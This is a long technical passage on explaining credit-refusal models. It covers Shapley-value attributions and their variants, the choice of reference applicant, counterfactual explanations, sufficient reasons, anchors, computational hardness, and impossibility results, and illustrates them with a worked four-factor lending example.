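The most widely discussed factor scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, treat the factors as players and let v(S) be the model's output when only the factors in the set S are known. With N factors in total, the score of factor i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

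|S| is the number of factors in the set, and the last bracket is the change in output when factor i joins it. The fraction has a simple meaning. If the factors join one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the factors in S have joined before i. The Shapley value is therefore a factor's average effect over all possible orders.

The formula does not specify what the model should receive in place of an unknown factor. The simplest option is to use one reference applicant's value for that factor. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this method Baseline Shapley. Nair and colleagues adapted it to credit refusals, using an approved applicant as the reference.

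In our example, the calculation starts with the reference applicant's record, at −7, and replaces its four facts one by one until it matches the refused applicant's record, at 2.5. In all 24 possible orders, delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of short history and high utilization comes first adds nothing, and the other adds 4.

| Orders of replacement | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries | Total |
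|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 orders with short history before high utilization | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 12 orders with high utilization before short history | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Average of all 24 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

The set formula gives the same answer. Short history makes a difference only when it joins a set that contains high utilization. The four such sets have weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. These sum to one half, so the score for short history is half of 4, or 2.

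Integrated Gradients gave the same scores here, but the methods can differ. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that cubes the sum of two factors. When the factors have values of 5 and 1 and a reference of 0 for both, Integrated Gradients gives them scores of 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46. Both pairs correctly add up to 216, so the total cannot be used to decide which pair is better.

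Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the whole gap (the adding-up property).
- **Symmetry:** two factors that always have the same effect get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a factor that never has an effect scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games are added together, each factor's scores are added too.

Symmetry requires the even split between short history and high utilization. Without symmetry, a lender could use a single fixed order and report 0 and 4. Lundberg and Lee, who popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP, derived them from a shorter list of properties and claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved that claim, using a fixed order as the counterexample.

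A Baseline Shapley score of 3 for delinquency means that this factor raised the log-odds by 3 on average, across all the orders in which the approved record's factors can be changed to the refused record's. Removing a factor does not always lower the log-odds by its score. For the refused applicant, removing delinquency lowers the log-odds by 3, but removing high utilization lowers the log-odds by 4, twice its score, because the short history then no longer raises the log-odds either.

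The scores also depend on the scale of the output. If the same calculation uses probabilities of default instead of log-odds, short history and high utilization score 26 percentage points each, delinquency 22 and recent inquiries 18. The scores still add up to the 92-point gap between the two probabilities, but their order is reversed, with the two factors that had tied for last now tied for first. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. That is a sensible convention for lenders, but it does not follow from the axioms.

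### A different reference applicant

The model approves 13 of the 16 possible applicants, and any of those 13 could serve as the reference. The table gives the refused applicant's scores against four of them.

| Reference applicant has | Reference score | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four marks | −7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
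| A short history only | −7 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| A short history and high utilization | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A delinquency and recent inquiries | −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same model and the same refused applicant. High utilization is the leading factor in the second row but scores zero in the third, because the reference applicant there also has high utilization. A score depends on the reference applicant, so "delinquency contributed 3" is incomplete without specifying the approved applicant used for comparison.

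Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference group matters in simulated credit data. They compared each declined applicant with 50 approved applicants near the cut-off, chosen either at random or because the model's trees sorted them most similarly to the declined applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading factor for 32 percent of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for about 7 percent. At least in this simulation, the choice of reference group mattered more than errors in the model.

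In the most extreme case, replacing the random references with similar applicants lowered the delinquency score from 1.87 to 0.61 and raised the revolving credit score from −0.07 to 1.14, because the similar applicants all had delinquencies too but used much less of their credit. It is risky to treat scores as percentages, because one score can exceed the total gap. Against the random references, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of only 1.76, since other parts of the record counted in the applicant's favor. The age of the credit file contributed 0.40 toward refusal, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation favors young files when utilization is high, so this score came from an interaction between file age and utilization and doesn't show that a long history is bad in general.

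Lenders can choose a reference in several ways. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly set the factors at or near their best values among approved applicants, and suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. In their demonstration, they set each of ten factors at its 75th percentile, which produced a reference applicant with a 1.6 percent probability of default. A declined applicant had a 29.4 percent probability of default, which was 3.24 higher than the reference in log-odds. The age of the credit file accounted for 1.93 of this gap, inquiries in the past year for 1.01, and the other eight factors together for 0.30.

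The choice of reference can also make an explanation more useful to the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if the reference matches the applicant on factors nobody can change, such as age, those factors score zero and the explanation focuses on the others. This would help someone planning a new application, but it could mislead as an account of the refusal, since a factor may score zero only because the lender chose a reference with the same value as the applicant.

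To avoid relying on one reference applicant, a lender can compare the applicant with many and average the scores. Across the four reference applicants in the table, the average scores are 1 for short history, 2 for high utilization, 2.25 for delinquency and 1.875 for recent inquiries. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that averaging the scores is correct. Averaging the reference applicants first, which here would produce an applicant with a quarter of a delinquency, gives the same result only in special cases such as linear models.

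### Filling in the missing factors

Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional Shapley values, average over references drawn from a whole population. When a factor is missing, the software fills it in with values from other people's records, whether or not those people match the facts it has kept. Conditional Shapley values use only people who share the known facts. The difference matters whenever factors are correlated, as they usually are in credit files.

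Suppose the lender's data also include a flag for contact with a collection agency, which is set for every applicant with a delinquency and nobody else. The model doesn't use the flag. If 20 percent of applicants have a delinquency, the model's 3 points for delinquency average 0.6 per applicant, and our refused applicant is 2.4 above that average. The marginal method assigns 2.4 to delinquency and 0 to the flag. The conditional method assigns 1.2 to each, because learning about either one reveals the other. Baseline Shapley, with a reference applicant who has neither, assigns 3 to delinquency and 0 to the flag.

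A marginal score is a factor's average effect on the output when the other missing values are filled in from randomly chosen people. A conditional score is the average change in the expected output when someone learns the factor's value. Readers easily mistake a conditional score for evidence that the model used the factor. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model for diabetes that ignored seven of its ten factors, and all seven still received non-zero conditional scores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a linear example in which an unused factor scores as high as one the model uses.

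Giving a score to a fact that the model never considered can help a regulator who suspects that the model is using a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. In a notice of refusal it is a serious flaw, because the lender could cite that fact as a reason.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. If no one else in the training data shares any of an applicant's values, such as an exact dollar balance, each factor alone identifies the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all factors then get equal scores, regardless of the model. Software can treat nearby values as matches, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be to count as a match.

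Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that duplicated factors cause another problem. For the 4-point interaction alone, suppose half of all applicants have a short history and, independently, half have high utilization. An applicant with both gets a conditional score of 1.5 for each factor. Adding an exact copy of the utilization factor to the data changes the scores to 1.67 for short history and 0.67 for each version of high utilization. Short history now scores well above either version, although the model's decisions are unchanged.

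Marginal scores give no credit to factors the model doesn't use, but computing them requires made-up applicant records. Utilization, for example, is balance divided by credit limit, so a record that combines one applicant's balance and limit with another's utilization is impossible. The model never saw such a record in training, so its output may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22. Baseline Shapley also mixes two people's records, so it has the same weakness as the marginal method.

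As a practical remedy, credit modelers move linked factors together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilization as one block that the software replaces as a whole. Nair and colleagues did the same with three measures of late payment. For one declined applicant, these measures scored 1.85, 0.98 and 1.71 separately, while the age of the file scored 1.57. As a group they scored 4.48, against 1.79 for file age, which makes it much clearer that late payments were the main reason. The lender still has to decide which fact in the block to name. Grouping also doesn't rule out every odd record, since facts from different blocks may not fit together. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) presents a more general remedy, which keeps the calculation within the region where real data lie.

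All these versions are in use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and estimates it with large networks pre-trained on tables of data. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) describes Kernel SHAP, a marginal method that fills in absent factors from a random record. Sudjianto and Burakov's credit work (October 2026) uses Baseline Shapley with approved references.

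The name SHAP does not identify which version someone used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but assumed the factors were independent to make the calculation practical, which in effect produces marginal scores. For a credit refusal, Baseline Shapley with linked factors grouped into blocks seems the best fit of the three. It gives unused factors a score of zero, and its reference can be an actual approved applicant.

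### Too many combinations

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of known and unknown factors. Four factors have 16 combinations and 20 have about a million, a number Nair and colleagues still consider manageable. Nubank's 291 conventional factors have far too many combinations for any computer to evaluate. With marginal or conditional filling, each combination also requires averaging over many records.

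One way out is to sample. Software can draw a few thousand orders at random and average each factor's effect over them, at a cost of roughly one model call per factor for each order. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, instead fits a weighted sum to a sample of combinations, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. A combination with k of M factors known gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

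where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors out of M. With four factors, the weight is 0.25 when one or three are known and 0.125 when two are known. LIME favors records close to the applicant, whereas Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to records close to either end of the comparison. With every combination included, these weights make the fit return the Shapley values exactly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this kind of regression gave much more accurate estimates for nonlinear models than averaging over sampled orders. Either way, a score from a sample carries some random error, which could decide the order of two close reasons.

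TreeSHAP, introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), is a faster method for decision trees that avoids the sampling error. It relies on each path through a tree involving only a few factors. As it moves down the tree, it tracks what share of all possible combinations would reach each leaf, so it never has to list them. It scores each tree separately and adds the results, which the additivity axiom permits. The computing time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of 4, this product is 128,000. The original version fills in missing factors using the proportions of training cases that went down each branch, a rough form of the conditional approach. A marginal version also exists.

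Grouping factors into blocks also saves time. With six blocks, Sudjianto and Burakov computed exact scores using 64 model evaluations for each of 50 reference applicants, or 3,200 in total. They warn that adding up the TreeSHAP scores of the factors in a block generally doesn't give the block's score. In Nair and colleagues' example, the three separate scores for late payments sum to 4.55, while the group's score is 4.48.

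The difficulty of the calculation depends on both the model and the version of the Shapley value, so *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) analyzes the conditional, interventional and baseline versions separately. Scores are much easier to compute for a model built from known pairs of factors than in the general case. Nair and colleagues need four evaluations per pair, so ten factors, which form 45 pairs, require 180 evaluations instead of 1,024.

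### Do the axioms describe importance?

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values satisfy the axioms but deny that the axioms, especially additivity, capture what people mean by importance. Additivity is useful when a model is a sum, and for a linear model with independent factors the Shapley values match the usual intuition that a factor's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Other models give odd results. If a model multiplies two independent factors that each have an average of zero, a case with values 10 and 0.1 has an output of 1, and each factor scores 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other.

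A defender of Shapley values can reply that the equal scores are right. If either factor is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the result depends equally on both. The same argument supports the scores of 2 and 2 for short history and high utilization, since the model deducts the 4 points only when both are present. This is a reasonable way to divide credit fairly, but the scores don't show that the two factors work only together. A model that deducted 2 points for each separately would produce the same four scores against the same reference applicant. A lender that saw only the scores could easily write the first section's false notice, which lists four separate deductions.

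Kumar and colleagues also argue that a score is a poor guide to action. Their example is a model with one factor, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the factor's score is +2. That person might try to increase the output further by raising x, but any change from 1 would lower it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more general results of this kind for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds cases in which a factor that is irrelevant to a prediction gets a higher score than a relevant one.

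Their remaining objection is to what the scores compare an output with. Research on human explanation suggests that people who ask why something happened usually have a particular alternative in mind. Marginal and conditional scores explain why an output differs from the population average, which may not be any real person's output. Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, address this by choosing the reference cases explicitly, so that the scores explain why the model gave this output rather than the one it gave for a particular other case. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can be suitable in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. A credit refusal is close to such a setting, because the applicant wants to know why the lender refused them but approves others.

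Even then, they point out, the score is an average over many partial changes and does not describe the effect of any single change. In our example, delinquency has the highest score, but removing it alone leaves the log-odds at −0.5, above the cut-off of −1, so the lender would still refuse the loan. High utilization is tied for the lowest score, yet removing it alone lowers the log-odds to −1.5, so the lender would approve the loan.

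## Changes that would reverse the decision and facts that were enough for it

Two kinds of explanation can be tested. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a loan applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. A lender can test the counterfactual "without the high utilization, we would have approved the loan" by changing one entry in the applicant's record and running the model again. A Shapley score of 2 cannot be tested this way because it averages the effects of many partial changes.

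For the four-factor denial, a few runs of the formula are enough to find both. The lender refuses credit above a score of −1.

| Change to the record | Log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | Refused |
| No short history | −1.5 | Approved |
| No high utilization | −1.5 | Approved |
| No delinquency | −0.5 | Refused |
| No recent inquiries | 0 | Refused |
| No delinquency and no recent inquiries | −3 | Approved |

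The applicant could therefore have got the loan with a longer history, with lower utilization, or with neither a delinquency nor recent inquiries.

The refusal has two smallest sufficient reasons. Short history, high utilization and a delinquency lead to refusal with or without recent inquiries, since the score is then at least 0. Short history, high utilization and recent inquiries also lead to refusal with or without a delinquency, since the score is then at least −0.5. No smaller set of facts is enough. Delinquency and recent inquiries have the two highest Shapley scores, yet an applicant with only those two marks scores −1.5 and gets the loan.

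Each sufficient reason has to include at least one fact from every counterfactual. Otherwise the applicant could make a counterfactual's changes while keeping all the facts in the reason, and the decision would flip. This is why both reasons contain the short history, the high utilization and one of the other two marks.

These explanations also show the interaction, which the Shapley scores did not. If the model instead added 2 points each for short history and high utilization, the Shapley scores would be the same. But lower utilization alone would then leave the applicant at 0.5, still refused, and any three of the four marks would be enough for a refusal.

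### Searching for the nearest approved record

Factors such as income can take many values, so the lender needs a way to search for changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed one. In their standard example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the record x′ to solve

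min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, f the model's output, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes large changes to the record. The software solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. If the model is a neural network, the software can use the same gradient methods used to train it.

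The distance measure has to compare pounds of income with years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up the absolute changes instead of their squares also tends to concentrate the change in a few factors, which shortens the explanation.

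The nearest record that would change a prediction can depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, score on the LSAT admission test and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Under plain squared distance, the nearest record with an average prediction had an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, far off the scale. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

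For two Black students in the same data, the nearest record also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the facts the decision depended on.

Several changes would usually reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals. A single counterfactual may name something the applicant cannot change and omit something they could easily change. In the four-factor case, a search that counts changed facts ranks short history and high utilization equally. If the lender reports only the short history, the applicant learns that waiting several years would help, but not that paying down a card might be enough.

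### From a true statement to useful advice

One remedy is to search only for changes that a person can make. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this is harder than it seems, because changing a factor in a model is different from taking an action in real life.

Their main example is a model that uses income and length of employment. Suppose an applicant learns from a counterfactual that $5,000 more income would have been enough. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment resets to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, both factors go up, and she may need less than the extra $5,000. If the explanation covers only income, she gets no warning that changing jobs could hurt her application.

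The same change can also be harder for one person than for another. One applicant can move to a better-paid job immediately, while another would have to work grueling hours for six months to earn a raise. A distance computed from the lender's data doesn't reflect this difference. The distance can also vary between lenders. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job and a competitor whose data make it $10,000, so the two might recommend different changes to the same person.

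The advice also depends on assumptions about the model. If the model favors people who have been in a job for two to four years but not those who have stayed five or more, an applicant who stays too long on that advice will end up worse off. The change that would secure a high-interest loan may also be quite different from the one that would secure a low-interest loan. Lenders also retrain their models, so correct advice can go out of date.

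Barocas and colleagues warn that leaving out factors people can't change could hide the fact that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race, and make applicants believe the result was under their control. In the four-factor case, advice about utilization alone would be true and practical, but the applicant would not learn that this model penalizes high utilization only in combination with a short history.

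Lenders could tailor the advice by finding out about each applicant's health, family and plans, but this would seriously intrude on applicants' privacy. They could also offer many counterfactuals or an interactive tool, but with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model. And if the lender chooses which counterfactual to give, it may choose the one that leads to the most profitable loan.

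These are strong objections to using counterfactuals as advice, but much weaker objections to using them as explanations of a past decision. "With lower utilization and everything else the same, the model would have approved you" is true even if nobody could lower their utilization without changing something else. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats factors as independent, but they defend this assumption when the goal is to find errors in the data. Correcting a wrong entry often changes only that entry. The nearest counterfactual can still miss the error. If the delinquency in our example belonged to someone else, an explanation about utilization would not mention it, and correcting that error alone would not reverse the refusal.

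### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Checking a counterfactual takes one run of the model, but proving that no smaller change would work can take much longer. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results. For a single decision tree or a simple weighted sum, fast algorithms can find the closest counterfactual. For neural networks and sums of many trees, which are common in credit, the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it quickly in every case could also quickly solve a huge range of other problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. Even for a weighted sum, the problem becomes hard if the changed record has to look realistic, as judged by a neural network.

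Even an approximate answer is hard to find in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, assuming P and NP differ, as is usual, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of Wachter's objective. The theorem applies to sums of trees and to networks with just one hidden layer, where each input is either yes or no.

This is less of a problem for lenders than it sounds. The proofs use models that encode a logic puzzle, so finding any input with the desired output is already hard. A lender has thousands of approved applicants on file, and each one's data is a valid counterfactual, though perhaps a distant one. If distance is the number of yes-or-no factors that change, it can't exceed the total number of factors.

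Finding a short counterfactual also takes fairly little computation. Suppose a lender uses 291 factors, the number of conventional factors at Nubank, and replaces some of an applicant's values with those of one reference applicant. A computer can try all 42,486 ways to replace one or two values. Trying every set of up to four takes about 297 million runs, which is a lot of computation but possible for an important case. Artelt and colleagues recommend accepting counterfactuals that are good enough, and note that most of the hardness results do not cover continuous factors such as income.

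### Facts that were enough

Sufficient reasons are harder to check. Let f be the model's decision and S a set of facts from the applicant's record x. The set S is sufficient if

f(z) = f(x) for every record z that agrees with x on S

The whole record is always sufficient, so only small sets are interesting. Researchers use two definitions of "small". A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any fact makes it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if no other sufficient set has fewer facts. Suppose a bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, and so are four lesser marks, but only together. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the bankruptcy is cardinally minimal.

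The lender also has to decide which records count as "every record". In the four-factor case, only the four marks vary. If income could vary too, an applicant with three of the marks and a very high income might get the loan, and the reason would then have to include income.

With hundreds of factors, there are too many records to check. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore settle for rules that nearly always hold. An anchor is a rule that fits the applicant and leads to the same decision for almost all randomly generated records that also fit it. The share of those records that get the same decision is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all generated records that fit it. With the sixteen possible applicants equally likely, some of the rules for our refusal are:

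| Facts in the rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19% |
| Delinquency, recent inquiries | 25% | 25% |
| Short history | 50% | 38% |
| Short history, high utilization | 25% | 75% |
| Short history, high utilization, delinquency | 12.5% | 100% |

The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates the precision of each possible addition from samples, draws more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and stops when the samples give enough confidence that the rule's precision meets a set threshold. With the 95 percent threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues used, it would continue until the rule included three facts in our example. Ideally, the algorithm would find the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software looks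 for the shortest rule instead, because shorter rules tend to have wider coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which Lending Club loans would go bad. For one loan, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behavior on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

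Precision depends on how the software generates the records. Suppose 80 percent of the generated applicants had a delinquency and, independently, 80 percent had recent inquiries. The rule "short history and high utilization" would then have a precision of 96 percent and would qualify as an anchor, even though the model is the same. Those two facts would still not be enough for a denial, because the model approves applicants who have both of them but no delinquency or recent inquiries.

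*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* poses the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that usually preserves the output when the other inputs vary at random. For a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to finding the shortest rule with a given precision. In our example, preserving the refusal every time takes three facts, but two are enough if the decision may change in a quarter of cases.

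Finding this set is extremely hard in general, partly because testing even one set requires working out how often the decision stays the same across all the ways of filling in the other inputs. The problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which researchers assume is significantly harder than NP. Approximation doesn't help much, because unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better result than listing every input.

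The rate-distortion method gives each input a relevance between 0 and 1 and uses gradients to keep both the total relevance and the expected change in the output low. It estimates that change by passing an approximate bell-curve distribution through the network one layer at a time. In a test on handwritten digits, restoring its highest-ranked inputs first recovered the network's output faster than using rankings from LIME, SHAP and several other methods. On photographs, it did better only when a small share of the inputs had been restored.

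### What software can prove

Proving that a reason is sufficient requires covering all the relevant records. Neural network verifiers can do this by calculating guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how checking whether one set of features is sufficient takes a single verifier query, while finding a minimal set takes many.

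The usual procedure starts with all the facts and tries to remove them one by one. In our example, removing the short history or the high utilization would allow an approval, so the software keeps both. If it tries to remove the delinquency next, it succeeds, because the other three facts still guarantee a refusal, but it must then keep the recent inquiries. Trying the inquiries before the delinquency would remove the inquiries and keep the delinquency instead. The result is always subset-minimal, but it may be much longer than necessary. In the bankruptcy example, software that tries to remove the bankruptcy first will succeed and then have to keep all four lesser marks.

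Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, note that even this procedure works only for relatively small networks. Each query is NP-hard, and finding a cardinally minimal set can take exponentially many of them. They show that neural additive models are an exception, because these models use a small separate network for each factor and add up the outputs, so the factors cannot interact. A verifier can therefore compute how far each factor alone could push the score toward the opposite decision. The algorithm sorts the factors by this amount and leaves out as many of the least influential ones as it safely can. After sorting, it would need only about nine queries for 291 factors.

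Proof can matter even for models this simple. Bassan and colleagues use public home-equity credit data from FICO to show how someone looking at the curve for each factor might wrongly conclude that one factor guarantees a favorable result. In their example, small changes in either of two other factors could reverse it. Sampling points along the curves can also miss their lowest values.

Credit models usually contain interactions. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that interactions make the problem as hard as it is for general networks, even if each one involves only a small fixed number of factors. They show that software can still find a smallest sufficient reason if the interacting factors form small separate groups. It works out each group's worst case separately, for every choice of which of the group's factors to hold fixed.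 For other models, they use a stricter definition that lets each interaction take its own worst case, even if no single applicant could produce all those worst cases. The resulting reasons are always sufficient, but they may be longer than necessary.

For models with small groups, the smallest reasons on the FICO data contained 21 percent of the factors on average, compared with 55 percent for one-by-one removal in a fixed order. With the data set's normal 23 factors, that is about 5 facts compared with 13. Finding the smallest reasons took about 12 minutes per case instead of 50. On the German Credit data, the averages were 31 and 66 percent. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed every pair of factors to interact and used the stricter definition, the average for the smallest reasons rose to 38 percent on the FICO data and 65 percent on German Credit.

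Five facts would almost fit in a notice, but these proofs cover only records close to the applicant's own, where the remaining factors differ by a distance of at most 0.1 in the model's units. A reason that also held for applicants who differed greatly in those factors could not be shorter and would often be longer.

### When a short explanation is exactly true

A counterfactual can be exactly true of a model of any size. One run of Nubank's model, which includes a 330-million-weight transformer, is enough to confirm whether a particular change reverses a decision. But the lender has to specify the change precisely, because "lower spending" could mean thousands of different edits to a customer's transactions, and the model might respond differently to each.

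Proving that a counterfactual is the nearest one, or that a rule has no exceptions, takes much more work, but such claims also tell the reader more. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that both are informative even about very complex models. If a counterfactual is the nearest, every closer record gets the same decision as the applicant. If a rule has 100 percent precision, every record it covers gets the same decision. A counterfactual from an ordinary search, or a rule with 95 percent precision, supports firm conclusions about other cases only if the reader knows that the model is fairly simple.

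The length of a sufficient reason depends on how close the applicant was to the cut-off. Suppose an applicant was refused with a score only 0.1 above the cut-off, and any one of thirty changes would lower the score by more than that. Each change is a one-fact counterfactual, so a sufficient reason has to include all thirty facts. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors for borderline cases may be longer. For an applicant far above the cut-off, two or three serious marks may have been enough for the refusal, while reversing it would take a long list of changes. A lender could give the first applicant a short counterfactual and the second a short sufficient reason, and both would be exactly true.

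Some refusals have no short explanation of either kind. For example, sixty minor facts might each add 0.1 to an applicant's score and leave it 3 points above the cut-off for refusal. Reversing the decision would then take thirty changes, and a sufficient reason would need thirty-one facts. The lender could truthfully say that any four of the sixty counted against the applicant, but those four would not have been enough for the refusal, and changing them would not have reversed it.

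## What a factor score or a counterfactual reveals about the model

Readers use explanations to draw conclusions about records other than the one explained. An applicant who learns that high credit utilization counted against her will probably infer that paying down a card would help, and perhaps that the lender would also refuse a friend with similar debts. Both inferences can be wrong even if the lender computed the explanation correctly, because the same explanation may be correct for many models that treat those other records differently.

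### Two models with the same score

Suppose the reference applicant has a utilization of 30 percent and log-odds of −2. The refused applicant differs only in having a utilization of 90 percent, and her log-odds are 0. By the adding-up property, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give utilization a score of 2.

At least two models fit these facts. In one, the log-odds rise in a straight line between 30 and 90 percent, so paying down to 80 percent lowers them by a third of a point. In the other, the log-odds rise to 1 at 70 percent and then fall back to 0 at 90 percent, so paying down to 80 percent raises them by half a point. The score is 2 either way, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a small payment would help or hurt.

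Bilodeau and colleagues, whose 2022 preprint appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, prove a general version of this. They treat the reader as running a hypothesis test on how the output changes when one factor moves by at most δ. She has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and uses some rule to choose between them from the factor scores alone. The rule's specificity is the probability that it chooses the first answer when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it chooses the second when the second is true. Both are worst-case values across models.

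A coin flip gives 50 percent on each measure. Always giving the same answer gives 100 percent on one and zero on the other. The two measures sum to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, and the theorem shows that rules that use the scores can't guarantee more:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This holds for every scoring method that has the adding-up property and is linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per factor, each factor gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

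The theorem also assumes a fairly rich class of models. For any pattern near the applicant that the reader wants to test, the class must include models that follow the pattern there and continue in two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Some reference cases must also lie outside that neighborhood.

The proof works like the utilization example. A model can follow any pattern near the applicant and a different one farther away. The pattern farther away shifts the average output over the reference cases, so it can set the score to any chosen number. Two models can therefore have identical scores even if one's output rises near the applicant and the other's falls.

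A gradient would distinguish the two utilization models, since one slopes up at 90 percent and the other slopes down. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing. But the applicant can't tell from the gradient at 90 percent what paying down to 40 percent would do.

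### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem leaves open the possibility that scores are usually a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a very simple family of models with one factor:

f(x) = axⁿ − x

They draw *a* from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and explain the output at *x* = 1. They conclude that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of the models.

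When n = 2 and the equally weighted reference cases are at −0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31 percent of draws. For instance, if a is 1, the score is −0.64, even though increasing x would increase the output.

The result as printed needs another condition. It requires only that xⁿ average between 0.5 and 1 over the reference cases. A single reference case at 0.8 satisfies this, but the signs then differ in only 2 percent of draws. The claimed range holds if the reference values average zero. In this family, at least, the score is a much better guide to small changes when the reference is close to the case being explained.

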